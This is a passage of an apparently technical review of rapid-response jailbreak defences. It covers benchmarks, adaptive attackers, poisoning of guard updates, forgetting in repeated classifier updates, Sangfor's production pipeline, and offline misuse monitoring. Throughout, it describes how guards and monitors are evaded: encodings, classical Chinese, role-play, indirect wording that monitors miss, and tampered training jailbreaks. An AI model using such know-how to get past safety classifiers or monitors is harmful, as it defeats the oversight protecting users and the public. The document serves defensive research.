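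A guard that blocked every encoded message would stop all the Cipher attacks in both tests. Its refusal rate would hardly rise, because WildChat probably contains few harmless encoded messages. The results therefore can't show whether the guard learned to detect harmful requests in encoded messages or to block encoded messages in general.

Using a language model to judge the attacks is less of a problem for comparisons than for absolute rates. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes JailbreakBench, the source of Peng and colleagues' judge. One well-known attack scored slightly lower on JailbreakBench than in earlier work, which the thesis attributes mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. Attack success rates from different benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable. In RapidResponseBench, the same judge scored the attacks before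 and after the update, so any consistent bias should largely cancel out of the factors. But when only two or three in-distribution attacks still succeed, one mistake by the judge can change the factor a lot.

An average over single attempts is also a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker succeeds. If each altered attack has an independent 2.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. At the estimated in-distribution rate of 0.15%, the chance is about 14%. Real attempts are not independent, because a guard that blocks one version of an attack will usually block similar ones, and a developer can suspend an account after repeated blocks. Even so, a 15-fold reduction may stop casual users but not a determined attacker.

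AdvBench requests are also short and general, and a jailbreak counts as a success if it gets one harmful answer. The benchmark doesn't test whether the jailbreak is universal, so it may overstate the danger from the attacks that remain.

### A partial rerun with newer models

The models in the original tests date from 2024 or earlier. Huang and colleagues repeated part of the method with Llama Guard 4 and newer Gemini models, in a paper mainly about attacks on rapid response itself. They used 300 observed jailbreaks for each of three strategies, PAIR, Crescendo and Cipher. They generated 3,000 variants from these and added 3,000 WildChat prompts.

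Huang and colleagues trained the guard until it correctly classified at least 90% of a validation set for each strategy. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 99.6% reduction that Peng and colleagues found, which was in how often attacks obtained a harmful answer. The protected model can refuse an attack that the guard has missed, so an attack can fail even when the guard doesn't recognise it. The 90% was also the threshold for stopping training, so it doesn't show how well the guard could have done.

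The rerun shows that the recipe can be applied to a newer guard. It doesn't test whether one observed jailbreak per strategy is enough, because it used 300. It generated only three or four variants of each, compared with about 1,000 in the original experiment.

It also measures false positives more broadly, on four sets of harmless prompts. Without any tampering, the retrained guard blocked 0.8% to 3.2% of the prompts in each set. Two sets came from WildChat, one came from another collection of real conversations, and one consisted of prompts written to resemble dangerous ones. Even the lowest figure is 16 times the share of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged. The comparison is rough because one set was difficult by design, but a developer would probably have to reduce these rates before using such a guard in a popular product.

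Huang and colleagues also had a newer language model check the PAIR jailbreaks published with the benchmark, and it judged 10% of them harmless. Some disagreement with the original judge is expected, because the newer model assessed the prompts, while the original judge assessed whether the attack obtained a harmful answer. Still, some of the observed "jailbreaks" may have been harmless, so the training data may contain mislabelled examples besides the unfaithful variants.

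### Attackers who respond to the update

Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so their test shows whether certain plausible changes get past the update, but no attacker probed the updated guard for remaining weaknesses. A real attacker can try one change after another and needs only one that works. Ming and colleagues point out that the benchmarks researchers commonly use for guards don't grow as new jailbreaks appear, so a good score may be a poor guide to how a guard will handle later threats.

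Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing test needs human attackers as well as the strongest possible attacker, who knows how the defence works and has no artificial limit on computing power. RapidResponseBench doesn't meet this standard, but the standard is meant for measuring the worst case. A more useful test of rapid response would measure how many queries an attacker needs to find a working jailbreak before and after each update.

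Attackers who adapt to a fixed safeguard can get past it even when published attacks fail. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) protected a language model with input and output classifiers that had a few examples in their prompts. They allowed the system to refuse 15% of harmless prompts, far more than most services could accept, which made the test easier for the defender. On requests related to catastrophic misuse, the best published attack they tried obtained no harmful answers, even with 40 attempts per request. An attack they designed for this kind of system succeeded on 71% of the requests, and a version developed without access to the target succeeded on 33%.

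This result shows that a safeguard can stop every attack in a fixed test and still fail most of the time against an attacker who adapts. It doesn't measure rapid response, because nobody had updated those classifiers in response to an attack. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) similarly reports that two attacks that learn from their failures defeated both Llama Guard 3 and a defence that looks up stored safety rules. It argues from this that defences should be updated, since an attacker who keeps learning gains an advantage over a defence that stays the same.

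Some newer systems keep updating. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) revises its own store of knowledge about attacks, and its input check detected 93.1% of attacks from more than ten known families. It can therefore cover many types of attack at once, but a test on known families doesn't measure how well it works once the attacker responds.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard against an automated attacker that collects strategies, combines them and learns from failed attempts. In each round, they retrained the guard on attacks aimed at its current version and on harmless prompts disguised in the same ways. The final guard recognised an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks and let nearly all ordinary harmless prompts through.

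This is a good result, but an average over benchmarks is weaker evidence of how well the finished guard would block an attacker who keeps working on it. Qi and colleagues' own attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against models from two earlier projects, whose developers had also trained them against improving attackers. Training against one adaptive attacker evidently didn't protect those models from a stronger one. Qi and colleagues also calculate that 200 strategies used in sequences of three give about 8 million possibilities, so a developer can't test every combination in advance.

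*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests more directly what happens when attackers respond to an update, though it studies AI agents that load add-on "skills" rather than jailbreaks in a chat service. The researchers first developed attacks against agents with no guard. They then improved a guard and ran the same attack process against the final version. The attacker had the same budget both times, including three rounds of refinement, so the difference in results shows how much the guard helped against an attacker who could adapt to it.

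Attack success fell in all six risk categories, but by very different amounts. It fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and the flow of data, and only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks in a category called "specification integrity". These figures don't apply directly to jailbreak classifiers, and an attacker with more than three rounds might do better. But they suggest that a safeguard can still help after attackers adapt, and that the average success rate can fall substantially even when the safeguard barely affects one class of attacks.

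Attackers can also target the update process. Peng and colleagues warned that someone who knew how a developer responds to jailbreaks might exploit that response. Huang and colleagues showed that tampering with the jailbreaks a developer collects can make the retrained guard block chosen kinds of harmless requests or miss harmful ones, even when only about 1% of the training data is affected. One protection they tested, a model that screens the collected jailbreaks, missed about 10% of the tampered ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the rest. Another, generating variants with a model trained to resist this kind of manipulation, reduced false positives in one targeted subject from 98% to 0%, although they expect that a stronger attacker could get around it too.

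## Studies and production records of repeated updates

A developer who relies on rapid response will update the same classifier repeatedly. An update that works well on its own can still do harm after many others, because the classifier may stop blocking older attacks or block more and more harmless requests.

### Forgetting and accumulated false positives

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a model loses earlier skills as it trains on new material. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, its weights, and each training step changes them to reduce errors on the current examples. If those examples are all cipher attacks, the model can get worse at detecting role-play attacks, and a test on cipher attacks alone won't reveal the loss.

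Changing only a small part of the model, as LoRA does, limits the damage. Mixing old examples into the new training data also helps. Training a fresh model on everything collected so far is the most thorough remedy, but it takes the most computing.

False positives can build up even if the classifier forgets nothing. Suppose a developer writes one rule for each new jailbreak, every rule blocks 0.1% of harmless traffic, and the rules make their mistakes independently. A harmless request gets an answer only if it passes every rule, so after 20 rules the share blocked is

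1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 0.0198

or about 2%. On a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, the first rule blocks 1,000 of them and the full set blocks about 19,800. Each rule would have looked fine when the developer tested it alone. If the rules tend to block the same requests, the total is lower. To keep it at 0.1% with independent rules, the developer could accept only rules that block about 0.005% each.

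Regular expressions accumulate mistakes in this way. A retrained classifier produces a single score, so the developer can raise the threshold until the overall false positive rate is back where it was. Every attack scoring between the old threshold and the new one then gets through, so the guard can miss many more attacks from a class it has only mildly forgotten. Suppose a guard blocks 1% of harmless requests after ten updates, and the developer raises the threshold to reduce this to 0.2%. The newest attacks probably score very high, so the share the guard blocks might fall only from 98% to 97%. If it has partly forgotten the first attack class, those attacks score lower, and the share it blocks might fall from 90% to 70%.

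*AdaptiveGuard* measured a similar trade-off in a detector that looks for prompts unlike its training data. At higher thresholds, the detector generally flagged fewer ordinary prompts by mistake but missed more jailbreaks.

### Tests for forgetting

*AdaptiveGuard*, a paper from two Australian universities and the toll-road company Transurban, first measured how an unpatched guard handles unfamiliar attacks. It disguised each of 100 harmful prompts in three ways. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of the plain prompts, but 50% when a template split the request into pieces for the model to reassemble, 20% when the request was embedded in program code, and 12% when it was in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

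They then built their own guard from GPT-2, an old language model with 137 million parameters, and updated it with LoRA on one jailbreak prompt at a time. They tried ten attack types, using about 50 prompts of each for updates and another 50 for testing. After the updates, the guard blocked 99% of the test attacks on average.

To check for forgetting, they also tested the guard on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 harmful and 314 harmless. They reported the F1 score, which counts both kinds of error:

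F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly blocked)

After its updates with LoRA, the guard scored about 85%, and its score never changed by more than 0.4 points while it learned a new attack. It scored 80% when the researchers fine-tuned all of its weights instead. They concluded that LoRA preserves old skills better.

Another possible explanation for the 80% is that the fully fine-tuned guard blocked almost every prompt. A guard that blocked everything would catch all 640 harmful prompts and wrongly block all 314 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 80.3%. The fully fine-tuned guard scored between 80.0% and 80.1% whichever attack it had learned, and it blocked every jailbreak in the tests. The updates contained only jailbreak prompts, so nothing in them would have discouraged the guard from blocking harmless ones. The researchers don't report the false positive rate separately, so this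 remains a guess. The comparison also makes the LoRA result less impressive, since 85% is only about five points better than the score from blocking everything.

In most of these tests, the researchers reset the guard to its original state before each new attack, so mistakes couldn't accumulate. In one test, they updated a single guard on all ten attacks in sequence. It blocked every test prompt, or 98% of them if each round of updates stopped once the guard was blocking 95% of the current attack. However, they tested the guard on each attack only after the updates for that attack, and didn't retest the earlier attacks at the end. The test shows that the guard could keep learning to block new attacks, but it can't support their conclusion that the guard could still block the earlier ones.

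Qi and colleagues saved their guard and their automated attacker at seven points as the attacker's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200, then ran every saved attacker against every saved guard. Later guards resisted the early attackers better than early guards did, which suggests that training on new attacks did not make the guard lose its defences against old ones. Later attackers also succeeded more often against early guards than early attackers did. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard saved at 50 strategies.

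The training took 20 rounds, each starting from the guard that the previous round produced. Each round used only 500 examples, for a total of 10,000, fewer than the 12,000 in Peng and colleagues' single update. Half of the examples were undisguised prompts, which helped the guard keep performing well on ordinary requests.

Qi and colleagues also tested how much repeated updates helped. Their final guard averaged 95.0% on harmful prompts, up from 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, the guard they started from. Training on the same number of examples from one fixed set, written by the strongest attacker, gave 89.6%. Training in rounds against an attacker with a fixed collection of 200 strategies gave 92.5%. About half of the improvement therefore came from training on a good set of attacks, and the rest from repeatedly finding and correcting the guard's current weaknesses.

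The updates also helped against unfamiliar attacks. Qi and colleagues excluded some families of attack from all training and used 30 strategies from them to disguise 100 harmful requests. The share of disguised requests that got past the guard fell from 54% at the first saved stage to 26% at the last. The share was 49% for a comparison guard trained against an attacker limited to 50 strategies. These results are more encouraging than a test on known attacks, but about a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks still worked even though nobody had adjusted them to this guard.

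This method is closer to adversarial training than to rapid response because a program searched for the attacks. A developer who patches from observed jailbreaks learns only from the attacks users try, and users may miss many possible attacks.

### The cost to harmless requests

In every round, 450 of Qi and colleagues' 500 examples were harmless, and half of these used the same kinds of disguise as the attacks. To test what the harmless examples contributed, the researchers trained one guard without the disguised harmless prompts and another without any harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each guard let through, first for everyday practical questions and then for prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals.

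| Training data | Everyday questions allowed | Harmless prompts that look risky allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No disguised harmless prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both weaker recipes produced guards that caught more harmful prompts than the full recipe's guard. A developer who measured only attack success would have chosen the guard that refused two in five everyday questions. Even the full recipe's guard refused one in five harmless prompts that look risky. Qi and colleagues report these rates for the finished guard, so it isn't clear whether refusals rose steadily over the 20 rounds.

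*GuardrailAgent* leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead keeps three collections of text: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of strategies from research papers, and answers that models gave after successful jailbreaks. One language model agent compares each new prompt with the first two collections, and another compares the model's answer with the third. If the second agent catches an attack that the first one missed, the system adds the prompt to the first collection. Adding an entry doesn't alter the others, so this design avoids catastrophic forgetting.

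The system can learn quickly. With no stored knowledge and all outside sources switched off, the input check detected 3.3% of attacks. After about 90 attack prompts, it detected 80.0%. Most of the gain came from attacks that reuse a fixed template, which the system recognised almost perfectly after a few examples. It did much worse on PAIR and TAP because both use a language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, which produces attacks with little wording in common.

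The system can learn only from attacks that it eventually detects. The researchers collected jailbreaks that had obtained harmful content from one of the protected models. The input check missed 13.7% of these, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those misses. The system therefore learned nothing from about five in six of the attacks that the input check missed.

Storing more examples can also increase false positives, since a harmless prompt might resemble any new entry. If the output check wrongly flags an answer, a harmless prompt could be stored as an attack and cause the system to block similar ones. *GuardrailAgent* blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless test prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Its rate was measured at one point in time, so it doesn't show what happens as the collection grows. The developer can at least delete a bad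 entry without affecting the rest, which is impossible with a fine-tuned model's weights. But checking a prompt takes 6.8 seconds on average and costs about $0.006, or $6,000 per million prompts, which is too slow and expensive for most chat services.

### How Sangfor builds an update

The most detailed record of repeated updates in a live product comes from Ming and colleagues. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, which sells the product, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The guard, a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, screens prompts and answers for Sangfor's customers. Since April 2026, the company has updated it mainly through an automated system called SESG.

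An update begins when Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat, which may be a jailbreak technique or a harmful subject that the guard was never trained on. The team describes the threat, including how to distinguish it from harmless content, and attaches at least 30 examples. Peng and colleagues needed only one example per strategy in their benchmark, so Sangfor's team may have to wait longer before starting a repair.

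For each jailbreak technique, a language model derives a set of rewriting rules from the examples. The rules for classical Chinese, for instance, cover archaic grammar and the use of allusions in place of explicit words. The system applies combinations of these rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. The security team has already labelled every request in the pool, and each rewritten request keeps the label of the original.

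Sangfor's system starts with a request known to be harmful and then adds the disguise, whereas in Peng and colleagues' proliferation step, a model imitated a whole jailbreak and often lost the harmful goal. Some harm can still be lost in the rewriting, so Sangfor's system discards any text that a reader could reasonably take for a genuine historical or literary discussion.

The harmless requests go through the same rules, and between 20% and 30% of them must be close to the boundary with harmful content. A new harmful subject has no disguise to copy, so the language models write new examples about it, and every harmless sample must be close to the boundary. In the gambling update, one harmless sample is a question about how banks can use data analysis to prevent illegal flows of money.

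Each round produces about 4,000 samples, half of them harmful. Three language models write the samples, partly because a single model refuses too many of the requests. Another stage checks every label against the security team's description and sends mistakes back for rewriting. It also checks that a new jailbreak technique appears with all ten of the company's categories of harmful content, so that the guard doesn't associate the technique with only one or two.

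The system then tests each sample on the current guard, which classifies it eight times. If any of the eight classifications is wrong, or if the guard's average confidence is 80% or less, the system counts the sample as hard and keeps it. For every four hard samples with a given label, it also keeps up to two easy ones if the guard already handles that label well, and up to one if it doesn't.

The easy samples matter because a guard facing an unfamiliar threat tends to make mostly one kind of error. Sangfor's original guard missed 57% of harmful gambling requests. With role-play, it caught nearly all the attacks but blocked 67% of the harmless requests. If the guard were trained only on its mistakes, most of the examples would have the same label, and it could overcorrect.

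Finally, the system trains a fresh model from the base model on the data kept from every round so far. What happens next depends on the F1 scores:

- If the new model scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data.
- If it scores at least 95, and its score on every earlier threat is within five points of the current guard's, the system approves it for release.
- In all other cases, the model gets a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct labels and penalises missed attacks more heavily than wrongful blocks.

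A threat that fails twice goes to the security team. The five-point limit applies to each round separately, so a skill could lose a few points every round and decline a long way without exceeding the limit. A guard can also get a high F1 score despite many false positives. Ming and colleagues' role-play test has 1,260 harmful prompts and 643 harmless ones. On a test with that mix, a guard that caught every attack could block one in five harmless prompts and still get an F1 score of 95.

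### Six rounds in production

Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six threats, three of them jailbreak techniques and three new subjects. The table shows the F1 score on each threat for the original guard, the version trained to handle that threat, and the version after all six rounds.

| Round | Threat | Original guard | After its own round | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
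| 2 | False claims about which country owns a territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 | Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6 | Requests written as equations | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

By the end, the guard's score on each earlier threat had fallen by no more than 0.6 points since that threat's own round. The final guard scored higher than the original on five of six public benchmarks of general safety and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. Ming and colleagues repeated the whole series with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and found the same pattern.

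Training from scratch each time is the likely reason, and it has been affordable so far. The system kept 50% to 70% of the samples in each round, or 2,000 to 2,800. The original guard had about 200,000 training records, so roughly 70 to 100 more threats would double that amount. At Sangfor's recent pace, this would take about a year. A company with a much larger guard might find retraining from scratch each time too expensive.

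A typical update took about 16 hours. The security team spent 2 hours confirming the threat and preparing the evidence, and the system took about 5 hours to write the samples, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train the model on eight high-end graphics processors. The two updates that needed reinforcement learning took about 24 hours. The same work took the security team 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times don't include how long attackers had been using the technique before anyone noticed, and the breakdown leaves out the release review that new versions have to pass.

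Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats. The system handled 14 of them, or about seven a month, compared with three or four before. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The system failed on it twice because the models that write the samples are weak in such languages. Attackers can exploit this kind of weakness deliberately, so the failure rate of one in 15 understates the risk.

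Ming and colleagues also tested the sample selection method and reported results separately for harmful and harmless requests. In this table, "Reversed" means that the system added more easy samples to the label the guard handled badly.

| Guard | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless blocked | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
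| Trained on all 4,000 samples | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Trained on hard samples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Reversed | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Sangfor's selection | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Training on hard samples alone clearly did worse. Using all 4,000 samples worked about as well as the selection method, so the main benefit of selection is a smaller training set. The absolute differences between these two approaches are small. For role-play, 1.4% and 1.7% correspond to 9 and 11 of 643 harmless prompts.

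Reinforcement learning raised the score in both rounds that used it, from 92.7 to 96.7 for classical Chinese and from 93.5 to 98.4 for role-play. In the role-play round it also raised the scores on all four earlier threats. However, the score on requests written as equations, which the guard had not yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7, so an update can improve a guard on every attack the developer tests and still weaken it against a later one.

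There are several reasons to treat the production results with caution. Ming and colleagues built the tests mainly from harmful prompts the guard had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. Large gains on such prompts don't imply equally large gains on ordinary live traffic, for which the researchers give no false positive rate. They also chose which six of the 15 threats to describe. The test on dangerous safety advice has only 184 prompts, so its final score of 99.2 reflects two mistakes.

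The researchers partly addressed this by recreating three published attacks, one for each jailbreak technique. They report F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 for the final guard. These tests contain no harmless prompts, which inflates F1 because the guard isn't penalized for blocking too much. The scores imply that the final guard caught about 89% of the classical Chinese attacks, 94% of the role-play attacks and 86% of the attacks written as equations, while the original guard caught about 60%, 70% and 56%. The updates evidently helped the guard detect the techniques in general, although it still missed more of these attacks than the production scores would suggest.

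Outsiders can use the nine published test sets to examine other guards, but they cannot confirm the repair times or the 14 successes, which the company reported itself. The detailed record also stops after six updates, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a tenth or fiftieth update.

### Checks on each update

Huang and colleagues showed that attackers can corrupt pipelines of this kind through the attack samples the pipelines learn from. A developer therefore has to check each update for deliberate damage as well as mistakes, and many of the same checks work for both.

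The first check is to vet the samples before training. Sangfor's system could start updates automatically, but Ming and colleagues deliberately kept human confirmation, partly to make the process harder to corrupt. Confirmation takes only about two of the 16 hours needed for each threat. Human review of every generated sample would be much slower, so Sangfor has a language model review them using the boundary its security team wrote. *GuardrailAgent* updates itself without human review, which is faster but means nobody is there to notice a bad sample.

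After training, the developer should test the new guard on old attacks and on harmless prompts kept out of training. The set of harmless prompts has to be large. If an update doubles the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer would expect wrongful blocks to rise from one to two in a test of 1,000 harmless prompts, and chance could easily explain that difference. With 100,000 prompts, the expected rise is from 100 to 200, which chance would be very unlikely to explain. *AdaptiveGuard*'s test had 314 harmless prompts and *GuardrailAgent*'s had 1,000, so neither could have detected an increase of this size.

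The developer should also break the results down by subject and style. It should take the prompts from a source that outsiders can't influence, because otherwise an attacker might be able to corrupt the test as well as the training data.

Some mistakes will appear only in live traffic. In a staged release, the developer first runs the new guard alongside the old one without letting it block anything, and people review a sample of the requests on which the two disagree. The new guard then takes over for a small share of users, and for everyone if the refusal rate stays normal. Ming and colleagues mention a release review but don't describe stages like these. Staging delays the repair, and the jailbreak keeps working for most users in the meantime. Adding one day of staged release to a 16-hour update would lengthen the repair to 40 hours. A developer might reasonably skip the early stages for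 a jailbreak that gives help with weapons and keep them for one that produces insults.

A developer can quickly undo a bad update by restoring the previous version, but this reopens the jailbreak that the update had closed, along with any others that later updates fixed. Sangfor has a better option because it trains from the base model each time. It can leave out the bad round's data and retrain in about six hours. When each update builds on the weights of the last, as in Qi and colleagues' method, the developer would have to return to the version before the mistake and repeat every later round.

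## How new jailbreaks are detected

Every update described so far began after somebody noticed a jailbreak. By then, attackers may have been using it for weeks. Developers learn of new jailbreaks through their own monitoring or from other people, and each route misses some attackers.

### Why a later check can succeed

A live classifier has to check conversations while users wait, and its false positives block harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's earlier classifiers increased computing costs by 23% and caused extra refusals, which limited their use.

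An offline monitor can take longer and use a larger model than a live classifier, and Anthropic says its offline monitors perform better for this reason. The monitor can also read the whole conversation, including later turns that reveal what the earlier ones were for. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but the user still gets an answer. If the developer keeps old conversations, it can search them again after learning of a new technique.

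A monitor that reads the whole conversation can still miss jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one that scores each turn for harmfulness and raises an alarm when the running total gets too high. This works only if the total rises during attacks and stays flat or falls in ordinary conversations. The monitor caught 306 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12.1%) and flagged 15.1% of 3,474 clean conversations. Jailbreaks made up 42% of the test conversations but only 37% of the flagged ones, so a reviewer would have found slightly more jailbreaks by picking the same number of conversations at random. The researchers had expected these attacks to defeat this method. A language model that reads for meaning might do better.

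### Blind spots that monitors share

An offline monitor adds little if it misses the same jailbreaks as the live classifier. This can happen if the developer trains both on the same examples or uses one to label training data for the other, but it can also happen without any shared data.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent of each the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Karne also tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Of those 344 requests, the best monitor missed 153 and the worst missed 321.

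Combining monitors hardly helped. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The best pair missed 108 requests and flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When Karne loosened the threshold of the best single monitor until it flagged the same share of harmless prompts, it missed 116 requests, so the pair caught only eight more.

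The monitors seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne changed the internal activations of one of them, Qwen3Guard, to imitate the effect of blunter wording without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%.

These monitors examined only the request. An offline monitor can also read the answer. Two automated graders agreed that the model gave harmful answers to 297 of the 344 requests, but they compared each answer with the original request, which a real monitor wouldn't have. In the *GuardrailAgent* tests, a check on answers caught only about one in six of the jailbreaks that the input check had missed.

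Developers can correct a shared blind spot once they know about it. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and its detection of answered requests rose from 24% to 89%. A blind spot that nobody has found is harder to guard against. The four text classifiers in this test missed many of the same requests even though they came from four different organisations, so using monitors from different developers may not be enough.

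### Why most alarms are false

Successful jailbreaks are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, 10 of which contain a successful jailbreak. Its monitor detects 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations:

real cases flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, checking them all takes about 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 full-time reviewers. Detecting every real case would add only one more. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 1.1 million.

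Benchmark scores can hide this problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that misuse makes up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic, so a monitor's F1 score is a poor guide to how it will perform in use. In *AdaptiveGuard*'s test of its detector for unfamiliar prompts, 96.8% of the alarms were correct, but more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, the service in the example would get 350,000 false alarms a day.

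*SITO* (2026) found similar problems in a commercial text-safety service, which missed about one in nine harmful English texts and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. At 10 million harmless texts a day, that would mean 130,000 false alarms. Some of the harmless texts in the test were harmful ones with small edits, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic may be lower.

In practice, the number of conversations that people can review determines the threshold. If there are 10 million harmless conversations a day, a team that can read 1,000 needs a threshold that flags about 0.01% of them, and has to accept the resulting detection rate. Some monitors have no such threshold. If a monitor gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and 0.05% of harmless conversations score 10, even the strictest threshold flags 5,000 a day.

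### Reducing the number of alarms

One remedy is to have a stronger model reread the flagged conversations. If it kept eight of the nine real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would have about 108 conversations to read. The gain is smaller if both models misjudge the same conversations.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic discovered in 2026 that its classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search about 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about 9 per million exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

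In the example above, a rate of 9 per million would mean about 90 alarms a day, which a small team could handle. So a strong model asked a narrow question can keep the number of alarms manageable. The search doesn't show how much such a model misses.

Clustering, or grouping similar conversations, also saves reviewers work. Suppose the 10,000 false alarms fall into 300 groups, such as crime fiction and chemistry homework, and the nine real jailbreaks form another. Reviewers who read three conversations from each group would read about 900 instead of 10,009. But if the nine users apply the same disguise to nine different subjects, a program that groups conversations by subject will put the jailbreaks in different groups.

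Developers can also count alarms by account. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 each. If false alarms were independent, fewer than one account a day would have three or more by chance. A user with ten successful jailbreaks would almost certainly have at least three, so reviewers could start with those accounts. In practice, false alarms cluster in some accounts, because a toxicologist or a crime novelist may trigger them every day. This method also misses attackers who use each account only once.

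Anthropic (2026) labels each group it finds behind misuse and tracks the group's activity over time. Detecting one member can then help detect the rest of the group. After discovering one criminal operation, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity, and gave the authorities technical details that could help them recognise it elsewhere.

### Looking for the unfamiliar

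The methods above search for signs of harm. Novelty detectors search for conversations unlike those in the training data, since some of these may be new kinds of misuse. Sangfor uses one to find harmful subjects its guard has never learned. The program converts each conversation into an embedding, finds the 10 most similar training samples, and calculates a score:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

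Here x is the embedding of the conversation, and x₁ to x₁₀ are the embeddings of the 10 nearest training samples. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The score is the average distance from the conversation to these samples. If the similarities average 0.9, the score is 0.1, and if they average 0.6, it is 0.4.

The program scores each training sample against the rest of the training data and sets the cut-off at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of samples exceed. It recalculates the cut-off after every update, so a subject no longer counts as new once the guard has been trained on it.

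If live traffic looked like the training data, 1% of conversations would still exceed the cut-off, which is 100,000 out of 10 million. Sangfor therefore clusters the conversations above the cut-off and sends only clusters of at least 30 to its security team. The team decides whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

Requiring at least 30 conversations in a cluster means reviewers don't have to look at isolated oddities, but it delays detection. If nine conversations a day on a new harmful subject exceed the cut-off, and the program keeps adding them to the same cluster, the team is alerted on the fourth day. At two conversations a month, it would take 15 months.

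*AdaptiveGuard* compares each prompt with two averages, one for the safe training prompts and one for the unsafe ones. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a difference in directions where the training data varies little:

d(x) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

In this formula, f is the guard's internal representation of the prompt, μ is one of the averages, and Σ describes how the training data varies. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds the 99th percentile for the training data, the system updates the guard without human review, so a harmless but unusual prompt could become a training example of an attack.

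Ming and colleagues tested this detector on their six threats. It flagged none of the false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, and only 20% to 60% of the samples for the other four threats. The detector competes with their own system, but the result fits the detector's design. Its developers used 17,176 jailbreak prompts to train it to distinguish strange-looking text from plain requests, and a false claim about a border looks like any other sentence. They also trained it only on prompts under 100 characters, because Transurban's customers write short questions, so it may partly be reacting to length.

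Sangfor's score can do better on new subjects because it compares meaning. But both detectors can miss a harmful request on a familiar subject in ordinary words, because neither its form nor its meaning is unusual. Karne's indirect requests are probably of this kind, so neither detector is likely to flag them as new, and the guard may not recognise them as harmful.

Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreak techniques by hand from customer feedback, its own attack tests, recent research papers and security forums. It doesn't use the company's novelty score for this. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of jailbreak techniques "unreliable" because the techniques vary so widely. Even new harmful subjects are found mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through. People therefore still do most of the detection, although Sangfor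 has automated most of the repair. Its update system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that build up over many turns.

### What other people report

A person who reports a jailbreak has usually seen it work, so reports need less filtering than alarms do. But each reporting channel depends on someone choosing to share what they know.

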